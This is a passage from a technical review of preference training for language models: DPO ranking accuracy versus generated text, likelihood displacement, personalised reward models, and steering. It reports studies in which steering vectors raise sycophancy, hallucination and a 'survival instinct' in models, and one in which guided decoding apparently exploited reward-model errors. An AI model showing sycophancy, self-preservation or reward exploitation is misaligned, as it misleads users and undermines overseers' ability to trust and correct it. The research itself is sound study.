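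Keeping the reference model's odds is also different from representing both camps. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu et al., 2025) describes the pooled preference distribution as the average of the users' distributions. If half the users always want S and the other half always want L, that average gives each answer a probability of 50%. A policy at the DPO optimum would still favour S by $10^{23}$ to one.

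The theorem depends on the true vote shares. A dataset that records one vote per pair, or only the majority's choice, looks like $\alpha = 1$, where the ideal odds are infinite.

It also depends on a single score per response being able to reproduce all the vote shares. Wills and colleagues measure departures from this condition by adding up the log-odds around a triangle of responses: the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. If scores generate the preferences, the sum is zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. In the dry-cleaner example, where V is the vague answer, 60% of raters ranked the answers L, S, V and 40% ranked them S, V, L. Every rater prefers S to V, which would make those log-odds infinite, so this calculation uses 95% instead. The log-odds are then 0.41 for L over S, 2.94 for S over V, and −0.41 for V over L. They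 add up to 2.94 rather than zero, so no policy can fit all three, however large the network.

The Borda result of Siththaranjan and colleagues then also applies to the implicit reward. If each pair is equally common, DPO's ideal implicit rewards rank S above L despite the 60% majority for L. That ordering agrees with 65% of the votes, while the ordering L, S, V would agree with about 72%.

An inflexible policy can fail even when the preferences fit the model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a policy that has only one parameter. DPO raised the average reward when each pair had ten comparisons, but with a different balance of comparisons it learned the wrong order and lowered the average reward.

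### How low the loss must go

Another theorem by Chen and colleagues shows why a falling DPO loss says so little about ranking accuracy. Let $c$ be the number of units of log-probability by which the reference model favours the dispreferred response (negative if it favours the preferred one). The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

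If $\delta$ is the policy's log-odds in favour of $y_w$, the loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(\delta + c))$. This loss falls as $\delta$ rises and equals the threshold at $\delta = 0$, where the two responses are equally probable.

Every pair starts training with a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693, because the policy and the reference model are still identical. The threshold depends on how wrong the reference model is. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$ and also gives the share of raters who would have to prefer $y_w$ for the optimal policy to reach the threshold:

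| Reference log-ratio $c$ | Highest loss with a correct ranking | Share of raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.474 | 62% |
| 20 | 0.127 | 88% |
| 53 (L against S) | 0.005 | 99.5% |

With L as the preferred answer, the example policy has a loss of 0.554. Training has reduced the loss by a fifth but has covered only 3 of the 53 units needed to reverse the ranking.

Real pairs can be much harder. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user says they will check a VPN service's reviews. The preferred response is a long paragraph about choosing a VPN, and the dispreferred one is "You're welcome." The reference model favoured the short reply by 458 units. Even at $\beta = 0.01$, the loss would have to fall to about 0.01 to reverse that ranking. The average loss after training was 3.05, well above the starting value, so training had probably moved the policy in the wrong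 direction on this pair. The hard pairs that Chen and colleagues examined were generally much longer than the easy ones, which suggests that length explains much of the difficulty.

### Accuracies measured in 2024

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for 16 open models, from GPT-2 to models with 7 billion parameters. Most preference-trained models scored below 60% on common datasets. The main exception was a synthetic dataset, on which accuracies ranged from 66% to 80%. On held-out pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, raw ranking accuracy was 46–47% for nearly every model, and length normalisation raised it to 50–53%. On held-out pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, which uses votes on Reddit answers, raw accuracy was only 23–25%. The preferred response was therefore the less probable one about three times in four, probably because Reddit users tended to prefer longer answers.

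The figures for UltraFeedback are much lower, at 1–2%, but they come from a stricter test. The policy had to put four responses in exactly the right order. Random guessing would do this 4% of the time.

Preference training had little effect on these accuracies. The next table uses AlpacaFarm, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses, to compare related models before and after this training. For Llama 2 and Gemma, the earlier model is the pretrained one, so the comparison also includes the effects of other training.

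| Model family | Ranking accuracy, before | After | Length-normalised, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 41.5% | 42.1% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 41.9% | 42.1% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.1% | 40.2% | 53.0% | 53.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 40.4% | 39.1% | 53.6% | 55.6% |

Because AlpacaFarm includes the individual votes, Chen and colleagues could use their first theorem to calculate an *idealised* ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that the optimal policy would rank correctly. They didn't know every developer's $\beta$, so they tried values from 0.01 to 10. Without length normalisation, the median idealised accuracy for the four trained models was 93–99%, more than 50 points above the models' actual accuracy. With normalisation, it was 73–98%, and the gap was 19–44 points.

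These idealised figures may be too high. The calculation treats four unanimous votes as about 99.9% support, but a response that only 80% of people prefer would win all four votes 41% of the time. The range is also puzzling. At $\beta = 10$, even 99.9% support only doubles the reference model's odds, so the idealised accuracy should be close to the reference model's own, yet the lowest figure for Zephyr is 90%. The trained models probably fell short of the optimum for typical values of $\beta$, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

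The same study tracked DPO training on Anthropic's data, using GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. In the Pythia run it describes in most detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings in the training set by the time validation loss reached its lowest point. The loss fell mainly because the implicit-reward gap widened on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. Rankings improved substantially only much later, after the policy had begun to overfit.

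Evenly split votes also complicate scoring. When AlpacaFarm's raters tied, Chen and colleagues counted the policy as correct only if it gave both responses nearly the same likelihood. Including these pairs lowered Zephyr's ranking accuracy from 42.1% to 36.4%. But their theorem implies that an optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between two tied responses, so it counts as wrong under this rule unless those odds were already close to even.

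### Later work on the reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive the same obstacle in terms of rewards. If the true reward gap between the responses is $\Delta r$, the optimal policy ranks them correctly only when $c < \Delta r/\beta$. A policy that has improved on the reference model but still favours the dispreferred response is in what they call the "undesirable solution space". The example policy is in this space whenever L is the preferred answer.

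Yang and colleagues also conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives when this condition fails. That seems too strong. With true vote shares and a flexible policy, both methods have the optimum given by Chen and colleagues' formula, even when the condition fails. The condition only determines whether that optimum ranks the pair correctly.

In DPO training, the weight on a pair's gradient is $\sigma(-\beta(\delta + c))$, which shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the ranking is still wrong. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction". For the example with L preferred, the weight is 0.43, whereas a loss without a reference model would give 0.99. A better reference model helps less than one might expect, since even a Llama 3 8B model that had already been through preference training favoured the dispreferred response in about 45% of UltraFeedback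 pairs.

Their method, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral on any pair where it favours the dispreferred response, and otherwise works like DPO. On Llama 3 8B, ranking accuracy was 55.9% after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. These figures come from ordinary pairs, where random guessing is right 50% of the time, so they don't show an improvement over the 1–2% that Chen and colleagues measured on the same dataset.

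Suppose equal numbers of raters prefer L and S. DPO leaves the reference model's 53-unit advantage for S unchanged, but HyPO would halve it, even though the votes give no evidence that either answer is better. HyPO uses the reference model only on the votes for S, so its loss is lowest when S's advantage is 26.5 units. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that HyPO may amplify labelling errors when the reference model correctly favours the answer that the label rejects.

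A correct ranking also doesn't mean that the preferred response became more probable. Suppose training lowers L's log-probability from −95 to −97 and S's from −42 to −102. A label favouring L then counts as correct on all three measures, although the policy is less likely than before to write either answer. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the DPO loss can approach its minimum as the dispreferred response's probability falls towards zero, whatever happens to the preferred one. If both become less probable, other responses must become more probable, and the preference pairs contain no information about how good those are.

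### Accuracy for each user

When people disagree about a pair, no fixed ranking can match every vote. Wills and colleagues prove that the highest possible implicit-reward accuracy is the average of $\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ over pairs, where $\alpha$ is the share of people who prefer a given response in the pair. The same ceiling applies to ranking accuracy if the policy has no information about the user. If half the pairs split 60/40 and half split 90/10, the ceiling is 75%, so a policy that scores 72% is close to the best possible. As a rough guide, Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which would imply a ceiling of about 84% if every pair had the same split.

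This ceiling applies when the evaluator compares the policy with individual votes. If the dataset records only the majority's choice, the ceiling is 100%, but reaching it means matching the majority's choice on every pair. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the labels were made to judge whether 72% is good.

Pooled accuracy also doesn't show whose preferences a policy ranks correctly. Suppose 80% of votes come from users who want brevity and 20% from users who want detail, and the two groups disagree about every pair. One policy always ranks the shorter answer higher. Another receives a description of the user in its prompt and ranks 75% of pairs correctly for each group.

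| Policy | Users who want brevity | Users who want detail | All votes | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ranks the shorter answer higher | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Adapts to the user | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Pooling the votes makes the first policy look better, although it gets every vote from the smaller group wrong, a fifth of the total. With majority labels alone, it would score 100%, and the evaluator could not tell that the smaller group exists. Weighting the groups equally reverses the ranking, but the evaluator should still report each group's accuracy, because an average hides the gap between them.

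*MixDPO* provides some evidence that such differences occur in practice. It measures the average log-probability difference between preferred and dispreferred responses on PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets with information about the annotators. For a small Llama model trained with DPO, this margin varied widely with annotators' education level and tended to be lower for groups with fewer votes. The test sets had only 425 examples each, so the results for small groups are imprecise. Length could also explain some of the variation, because long answers have lower log-probabilities and a group that prefers them will tend to have lower margins under any policy. Subtracting the reference model's margin for each group would help separate this effect from the effect of training.

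If the evaluator has reward vectors instead of individual votes, it can use them to label each pair separately for each preference direction. In the earlier example, the label would favour L for the user who wants detail and S for the dinner host. The evaluator must then include the direction in the prompt when calculating the policy's log-probabilities. Otherwise, the policy ranks S and L the same way for both users, so it matches the label for only one of them. Any errors in the reward vectors also carry over to the labels.

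Even measuring accuracy separately for each user may be too coarse. Guan and colleagues note that one person may want a professional tone in a technical discussion and an empathetic one in casual conversation, although most research assumes that a user's preferences stay constant. The dinner host may want S during the party and L the next morning if the stain is still there. An evaluator who pooled those two requests would measure 50% accuracy for any policy that ignored the difference.

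## Where likelihood accuracy and generated text agree or diverge

As one might expect, a policy that ranks good answers above bad ones sometimes writes good answers too. But the answers it writes are almost always different from the texts it ranks.

### Why a good ranking doesn't guarantee good writing

The policy in the wine-stain example gives the short answer, S, a log-probability of −40, so it would write S about once in $2 \times 10^{17}$ attempts. At a million answers per second, that would take about 7,500 years on average. The long answer, L, has a log-probability of −90 and would take far longer. A reward model that grades the policy's free generations will therefore never score either text. Training the policy to rank S and L correctly improves its average reward only if what it learns carries over to the answers it does write. It often will, because one network computes all the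 probabilities, and a policy that learns to favour S probably learns something about brevity. But the ranking doesn't guarantee this, because a policy with the same two log-probabilities for S and L could write either excellent advice or gibberish.

Ranking accuracy also compares individual texts, while generation depends on the total probability of all texts of a kind. Suppose the prompt mentions that the user wants detail, and the policy now gives S a log-probability of −60 and L one of −90. Ranking accuracy counts this as favouring the short answer by 30 units. Yet there are far more possible long answers than short ones, because every extra word multiplies the options. L has 60 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, which is what each token would have if the policy were choosing among about 4.5 equally likely options. Sixty such choices give about $10^{39}$ different long answers,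 enough to take up nearly all the probability. The policy would almost always write a long answer while ranking S above L. (Length normalisation would get this case right, at −3.0 per token for S and −1.5 for L.)

When users disagree, the two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. One policy might rank S and L correctly for both the dinner host and the user who wants detail, but write them both the medium answer, M. Another might rank S above L for both users, but write each of them an answer that suits them as well as their favourite.

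| Policy | Ranking accuracy | Mean preference-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks correctly for each user, writes M for both | 100% | 54.4 |
| Always ranks S higher, writes a suitable answer for each user | 50% | 70 |

An evaluator who relied on ranking accuracy would choose the policy that ignores the users' preferences whenever it writes.

### When both answers become less probable

DPO training can lower the loss while making both responses in a pair less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define *likelihood displacement* as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss falls. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred response, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

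Razin and colleagues' simplest experiment used one-word answers. They took statements from a dataset that asks a model whether it agrees with them, fine-tuned small models on the preferred word, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred word's probability before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Policy | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
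|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

In the top row, the probability mostly moved to the same word with different capitalisation or spacing, which is harmless. In the other rows, some of it moved to words with a different or opposite meaning. A policy that has learned to rank "No" above "Never" is correct on that pair by likelihood-based accuracy, even if it now answers "Yes". These answers were also very probable before training, so choosing pairs that the policy would plausibly write doesn't prevent this.

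The cause lies in how a language model chooses words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden state. Each word in its vocabulary has a list of its own, the unembedding, and the inner product of the two lists determines how probable the word is. Training on a pair pushes the hidden state towards the preferred word's unembedding $W_{y_w}$ and away from the dispreferred word's $W_{y_l}$. Razin and colleagues proved that the log-probability of any other word $z$ then changes at a rate proportional to

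$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

plus a term that is the same for every such word. If the preferred and dispreferred words are similar, most of what they share cancels in the difference, and what remains may point towards something else entirely.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each unembedding is a single number for how negative the word is, with "Never" at 4, "No" at 3 and "Yes" at −3. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives −1, so training to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes the hidden state away from negativity. One unit of this push lowers the inner product by 4 for "Never" and by 3 for "No", but raises it by 3 for "Yes". "No" gains 1 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains 6 on "No".

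For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score that they call CHES. If $H_w$ is the sum of the model's hidden states across the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the dispreferred one, the score is

$$\langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

In one experiment, models were trained on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback with different levels of similarity. The preferred responses' log-probability fell more on pairs with higher similarity scores and rose on the pairs with the lowest scores. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the drop.

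When users disagree about length, this score tends to be higher for a vote that favors the shorter response. Hidden states nearly always have positive inner products with each other, so a long dispreferred response raises the score. If every inner product were 1, the host's vote for S (20 tokens) over L (60 tokens) would have a score of 20 × 60 − 20² = 800. The opposite vote would have a score of 60 × 20 − 60² = −2,400. Training on the host's vote is therefore more likely to make the preferred answer less probable than training on the opposite vote.

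Displacement can cause ordinary safety training to make models refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, write two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts. They labelled refusals as preferred and trained the models on the pairs with DPO, solely to increase refusals. Both models already refused most of the time, so on over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model decided which was better. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts. The loss went down as it should, so the failure was visible only in the generated text.

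Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. Displacement may often be harmless in general chat, where, as Razin and colleagues note, DPO has improved many models.

Conflicting labels can make displacement worse. According to Razin and colleagues' analysis, a preferred response loses more probability if it is the dispreferred response to other prompts. This probably happens to stock refusals, which raters prefer for dangerous questions and reject for harmless ones. But opposite votes on the same pair cancel out at the start of DPO training.

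### Two tests with the same judge

To find out how often the measures diverge, researchers have to apply both to the same policies. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons. Unlike a reward model, it takes both responses as input together and predicts which is better. They used it both to relabel the training pairs and to judge the policies' answers, so a divergence between the two tests can't be explained by differences between judges.

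Tang and colleagues trained policies with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed implicit-reward gap instead of an ever larger one. The *offline* policies learned from a fixed set of pairs, while the *online* policies learned from pairs of their own new answers, which a smaller preference model labelled during training. The four tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. For each policy, they measured implicit-reward accuracy on 256 pairs from the preference dataset and the win rate against a strong fixed policy on 2,048 prompts.

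Offline training raised accuracy from chance to between 60% and 70%. The online policies stayed slightly below 50%, which is indistinguishable from guessing in a sample of 256 pairs, yet they reached higher peak win rates on all four tasks. Accuracy and win rate had little correlation within the offline training runs.

The training method affects both how accurately a policy ranks responses and how well it writes, so pooling the two kinds of policy creates a negative correlation. This correlation doesn't show that better ranking makes a policy write worse, or what would happen if a given policy became more accurate. Tang and colleagues give the same warning. They attribute the online policies' low accuracy to learning from their own current responses, which change as the policies improve, so the policies never spend long enough on any fixed set of pairs to learn to rank it.

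The preferred responses became less probable in every run, most of all in offline training. The offline policies still improved on the model they started from, at least for a while. This drop in probability, called displacement, is therefore common even when training works, so it isn't enough to show that a policy has got worse.

Tang and colleagues also tested policies on pairs of their own answers, which the policies would at least plausibly write. None of the policies, including the online ones with the highest win rates, ranked its own samples significantly better than chance. In theory, an optimal policy should do well on this test, but two samples from one policy are often about equally good, so these may be the hardest pairs to rank.

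Most of the study's policies had only 770 million parameters, though online training still had an advantage on most tasks with policies of up to 11 billion. The accuracy figures come from implicit reward on training data, so ranking accuracy on new pairs could differ.

### How agreement changes during training

Chen and colleagues compared raw ranking accuracy with win rate at successive checkpoints in one training run. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO for one pass through Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At each checkpoint, they generated answers to 500 training prompts and had GPT-4 judge them with AlpacaEval's automatic annotator.

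At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the policy's weights had moved far enough from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still going down, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting. A developer who watched only the loss and the ranking accuracy would have missed that the policy's answers were getting worse.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues changed how strongly the reference model counts in the loss. If $\delta$ is the policy's log-odds in favour of the preferred response and $c$ is the reference model's advantage for the dispreferred one, their loss is

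$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\delta + \gamma c)\big)$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference model. The value of $\gamma$ determines how hard it is to correct a wrong ranking. For the wine-stain pair with L preferred and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall to 0.005 to correct the ranking under ordinary DPO, but only to 0.068 with $\gamma = 0.5$ and to 0.693 with $\gamma = 0$.

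Chen and colleagues trained models with nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together when the reference model had a strong influence. When its influence was weak, the policy could move further from it, and the two measures diverged. Chen and colleagues speculate that widening the gap between the responses too much damages writing ability that the model acquired before preference training.

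These results fit Tang and colleagues' finding that win rates first rise and then fall as a policy moves away from its starting point, in both online and offline training. A ranking test that takes little compute could therefore be a reasonable guide to progress early in training. But DPO corrects few wrong rankings in that period, so ranking accuracy changes least during the period when it is most informative.

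Chen and colleagues used GPT-4, a general language model, as the judge rather than a reward model. A reward model trained on the same preference data might have kept giving higher scores after GPT-4 began to prefer the earlier answers, or its scores might have started to fall at a different point. The experiment also covered only one small model and one dataset, and with 500 answers, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about four points. The results show that ranking accuracy and the quality of generated text can diverge during training, but not when this would happen with another policy or judge.

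### Personalised reward models

A service with millions of users can't train a separate policy for each one, but it can adjust a single policy's word choices during generation. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models that accurately rank a user's preferences also guide this process well.

The technique is *reward-guided decoding*. At each step, the algorithm takes the policy's most probable next tokens and picks the one with the highest combined score,

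$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $v$ is a candidate token, $r_u$ is the reward model for user $u$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the reward. Suppose the policy is about to answer the dinner host. It gives "There", the start of a leisurely introduction, a log-probability of −0.4 and "Blot" one of −1.2. The host's reward model scores them 0.1 and 0.8. With $\lambda = 1$, "There" wins by −0.3 to −0.4. With $\lambda = 2$, "Blot" wins by 0.4 to −0.2.

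Rezk and colleagues defined *policy accuracy* as the share of preference pairs in which the preferred response has the higher combined score, summed over its tokens. This measure is the closest match to how the guided policy chooses its words, though it isn't based purely on likelihood, because the reward model contributes to the score. They asked whether a reward model's own accuracy predicts policy accuracy, and whether either predicts the quality of the generated text.

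#### From reward-model accuracy to policy accuracy

The TLDR dataset contains summaries and users with one of two style preferences. Rezk and colleagues trained reward models on ten users' choices, adapted them to 31 new users, and used them to guide policies of three sizes, up to 1.7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.31 for the smallest policy, 0.08 for the middle one and 0.09 for the largest. (They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair.)

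One personalised method, LoRE, did well on both measures. It learns several reward functions shared by all users and gives each user their own weights, much like a reward vector and a preference direction. Its reward models were 82.6% accurate, and its policy accuracy was about 81% at every size. Another method's reward models were 77.8% accurate, but its policy accuracy was only 53%. The unguided policies, which Rezk and colleagues scored by log-probability alone, reached 62–65%, and no other method clearly beat them. That comparison may partly reflect length, since the paper's formula averages over tokens for the unguided policy but not for guided ones.

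An accurate reward model can still guide decoding poorly because most reward models learn from complete answers but must score fragments such as "Blot the" during decoding. The size of the rewards also matters. If the policy's log-probability for S is 50 units higher than for L, the summed reward for L must exceed that for S by more than $50/\lambda$ to reverse the order, however reliably the reward model ranks L first.

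The correlations are weak evidence about reward models in general because only eight methods have both accuracies. If the two rankings of those eight methods were unrelated, tau would still be above 0.3 or below −0.3 more than a quarter of the time by chance. The results are compatible with either no relationship or a moderately strong one.

PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people in many countries, gave similar correlations of 0.17 to 0.29 with policies of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Rezk and colleagues report a "complete ranking inversion" on this dataset, because a method called VPL had the highest policy accuracy even though its reward model was almost 10 points less accurate than a global one trained on everyone's pooled preferences. But their detailed figures show this only for the two smaller policies. For the two larger ones, the global reward model was slightly ahead, at 64.5%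 against 64.0% and 63.8%. The comparison also used only one test pair from each of 139 users, which gives a margin of error of about eight points. On the full test set, the gap between the two reward models was only about four points. The PRISM results suggest that personalisation helped little, but they don't establish that the rankings reversed.

#### From policy accuracy to generated text

To test generation, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their papers. Each pair has the researcher's own title as the preferred response and the title of another paper on a similar topic as the dispreferred one. The guided policy writes a new title, and ROUGE-1 measures how many of its words also occur in the researcher's own title, on a scale from 0 to 100. This scoring doesn't require a reward model or language model to decide which title is better.

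The table gives results for a policy with 3 billion parameters. Each reward model guided the policy in writing titles, then scored those titles against the ones the policy wrote unguided. The win rate is the share of guided titles that scored higher.

| Guidance | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | Self-judged win rate | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 85.0% | 68.3% | 99.9% | 45.14 |
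| LoRE (personalised) | 65.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 45.14 |
| Global, averaging over tokens | 84.7% | 78.0% | 89.4% | 36.43 |
| GenARM (global, trained to score tokens) | 83.9% | 71.3% | 100.0% | 43.30 |
| VPL (personalised) | 43.6% | 66.8% | 50.5% | 36.00 |
| No guidance | – | – | – | 44.86 |
| Examples of the user's choices in the prompt | – | 75.7% | – | 45.63 |

The global reward model and LoRE differ by 19 points in accuracy, yet their ROUGE-1 scores are identical. The global model that averages over tokens has the highest policy accuracy with all four policies, which range from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. But its titles overlap less with the real ones than the unguided policy's titles do, by 7 to 11 points on ROUGE-1.

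The self-judged win rates are the most misleading column. GenARM gave its own guided titles the higher score every time, although they were less like the real titles than the unguided ones were. This would be expected if decoding had exploited the reward model's errors. None of the three measures predicted generation quality across methods. Their rank correlations with ROUGE-1 ranged from −0.19 to −0.02 over the four policy sizes. Rezk and colleagues interpret the negative correlations as a sign of this exploitation, but with so few methods, correlations this small can't be distinguished from zero.

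#### How far the titles can be trusted

Pref-LaMP avoids the circularity of self-judging, but it treats a single title as the only right answer. If the real title were "Removing Wine Stains from Cotton", then "How to Get Red Wine Out of Cotton" would share only two words and score about 31. A worse title that repeated more of the original's words would score higher. Rezk and colleagues also measured overlap in longer word sequences and similarity of meaning, but they still compared each output with that one title.

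The pairs and the generated titles may also test different abilities. Since the dispreferred title belongs to another paper, a reward model could often pick the right title by checking which one fits the abstract, without any information about the researcher's style. That would help explain why global reward models did as well as personalised ones. It also means that we can learn little from Pref-LaMP about users like the host and the owner of the week-old stain, since most readers would agree on which title belongs to the paper.

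The identical ROUGE-1 scores have another possible explanation. Rezk and colleagues chose the reward weight $\lambda$ for this dataset partly by its effect on ROUGE-1. If guidance tended to make titles worse, this would have led them to a small weight, and a reward model with a small weight changes few words whether or not it is accurate. The global reward model and LoRE scored within 0.03 points of each other at all four sizes, as expected if neither changed the policy's output much. Measuring how often each reward model changed the chosen token would test this explanation.

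The global model that averages over tokens provides the strongest evidence of divergence, because it had high policy accuracy but produced clearly worse titles at every size. Some of the other low scores are less reliable. For example, VPL's ROUGE-1 of 36.00 has a standard deviation of almost 15 across training runs, so one or two failed runs may account for it.

One row of the table uses likelihood alone, without a reward model. Rezk and colleagues placed eight of the user's past choices in the prompt and ranked titles by their average log-probability per token. As the policy grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, this accuracy went from 69.5% to 73.0%, 75.7% and 74.7%, while ROUGE-1 went from 38.2 to 43.1, 45.6 and 47.4. Both rose until the last step, when accuracy fell slightly and ROUGE-1 kept rising. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so comparing four policies of different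 sizes can't show that one measure predicts the other. But the two measures agreed more when likelihood wasn't mixed with a reward than the study's headline claim would lead readers to expect.

The practical evidence for using examples is also fairly strong. With the 7-billion-parameter policy, choosing examples that resembled the new abstract raised ROUGE-1 to 48.9, about three points above the best reward-guided method. The study also included P-DPO, a personalised form of DPO, but its figures are identical to two decimal places for all four policy sizes. This is probably a copying error, so the P-DPO figures can't support a conclusion about directly trained policies.

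### Multiple-choice answers and free text

*Steering* changes a policy's behaviour without training it. It adds a list of numbers, the steering vector, to the policy's hidden state as the policy processes text. To make a policy more sycophantic, for instance, a researcher can average its hidden states on sycophantic responses, subtract the average on other responses, and add the difference at one of the network's layers. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affects both multiple-choice answers and free text.

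The multiple-choice test resembles ranking accuracy with one-token responses, because the policy sees two options, A and B, and the result depends on which letter it favours. For free text, GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response showed the behaviour, and Hundia and colleagues rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. The table gives some of their results before steering and with steering at the best layer. The free-text results use vectors built from averages over whole responses.

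| Behaviour | Policy | Share of matching letters | Rating of free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring small immediate rewards | Gemma 2 9B | 0.24 → 0.98 | 0.33 → 1.00 |
| Hallucination | Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.28 → 0.66 | 0.15 → 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 → 0.88 | 0.39 → 0.89 |
| Survival instinct | Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 → 0.84 | 0.12 → 0.87 |
| Survival instinct | Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.48 → 0.80 | 0.39 → 0.45 |

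In most cases, steering worked on both tests. But Llama already chose the sycophantic answer 86% of the time, so the multiple-choice test left little room for an increase, while the rating of its free text more than doubled. On survival instinct, steering changed Qwen's multiple-choice answers a lot but its free text hardly at all. The two scales aren't equivalent, so a share of 0.86 and a rating of 0.39 don't contradict each other. A clearer disagreement is that, before steering, Gemma chose the survival-instinct answer more often than the other policies but had the lowest free-text rating for it.

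Hundia and colleagues built separate vectors for the two tests, so the results come from different interventions on the same model and are less directly comparable than they look. When they built Qwen's survival-instinct vector from the hidden state just before the model started writing, the rating rose from 0.41 to 0.99. Steering can therefore bring out this behaviour in free text, and the small change in the table reflects a poor vector.

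Some conclusions carried over from letters to text. Hundia and colleagues chose promising layers by measuring how well the hidden states of the two kinds of response separate, which takes little compute. Trying only the three best layers recovered a median of 97% of the possible improvement in letters and 90–100% in text, depending on how they built the vector. Predictions about individual answers carried over badly. For three of the five behaviours, the hidden state after a multiple-choice answer predicted almost perfectly whether the answer matched the behaviour, but the same method gave inconsistent results in free text. Averages over many prompts can therefore agree across the two formats even when a single answer in one is a poor guide to a single answer in the other.

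A policy may also lose the ability to write a sentence while it can still choose between A and B. Strong steering often produced nonsense, which the judge could misclassify as successful hallucination, so Hundia and colleagues accepted a setting only if more than 28 of 32 responses were reasonably fluent.

### A direct test for conflicting preferences

Few experiments compare likelihood-based accuracy with a learned scorer's judgments of the same policies. Of the four comparisons above, only Tang and colleagues' does so, and their golden model judged pairs instead of scoring each response. Chen and colleagues and Hundia and colleagues used general language models as judges. Rezk and colleagues used reward models, but each one judged only text it had helped generate, and their policy accuracy includes the reward. None of the four took both measurements for users who want opposite changes to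 the same answer.

A simple experiment could test whether a policy that ranks responses correctly for both the host and the user who wants detail also writes differently for them. A researcher would put one preference direction in the prompt and measure the policy's ranking accuracy for that direction. The policy would then answer new prompts for the same direction, and a held-out scorer would grade the answers. The researcher would repeat these steps for the opposite direction and compare the results.

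The number of policies matters more than the number of prompts. With 30 policies, a measured correlation of 0.3 between accuracy and reward would have a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.60, which is too wide to be useful. With 100 policies, the interval would run from 0.11 to 0.47. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so they don't count as separate policies. The researcher should also calculate the correlation within each training method, because pooling methods can by itself produce a negative correlation, as Tang and colleagues' results show.

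Until someone runs this test, a developer who monitors training with likelihood-based accuracy can also record the average log-probability of the preferred responses. If accuracy rises while that average falls steeply, the policy is moving probability to texts outside the dataset. Tang and colleagues saw such falls even in successful runs, so a developer who sees one has reason to generate and read some answers but not to stop training.

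## Reliance on reward models as judges, and independent checks

Research on conflicting objectives depends heavily on reward models as judges. A new method usually produces a policy that can follow many preference directions, and its developers have to grade answers for each one. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that takes a preference direction as input and guides a frozen language model's choice of tokens. In one experiment they compared four methods on about 1,500 prompts with 11 directions, ranging from all the weight on helpfulness to all of it on harmlessness. With one answer from each method per prompt and direction, that makes about 66,000 answers, which would take a person about 1,100 hours to grade at a minute each.

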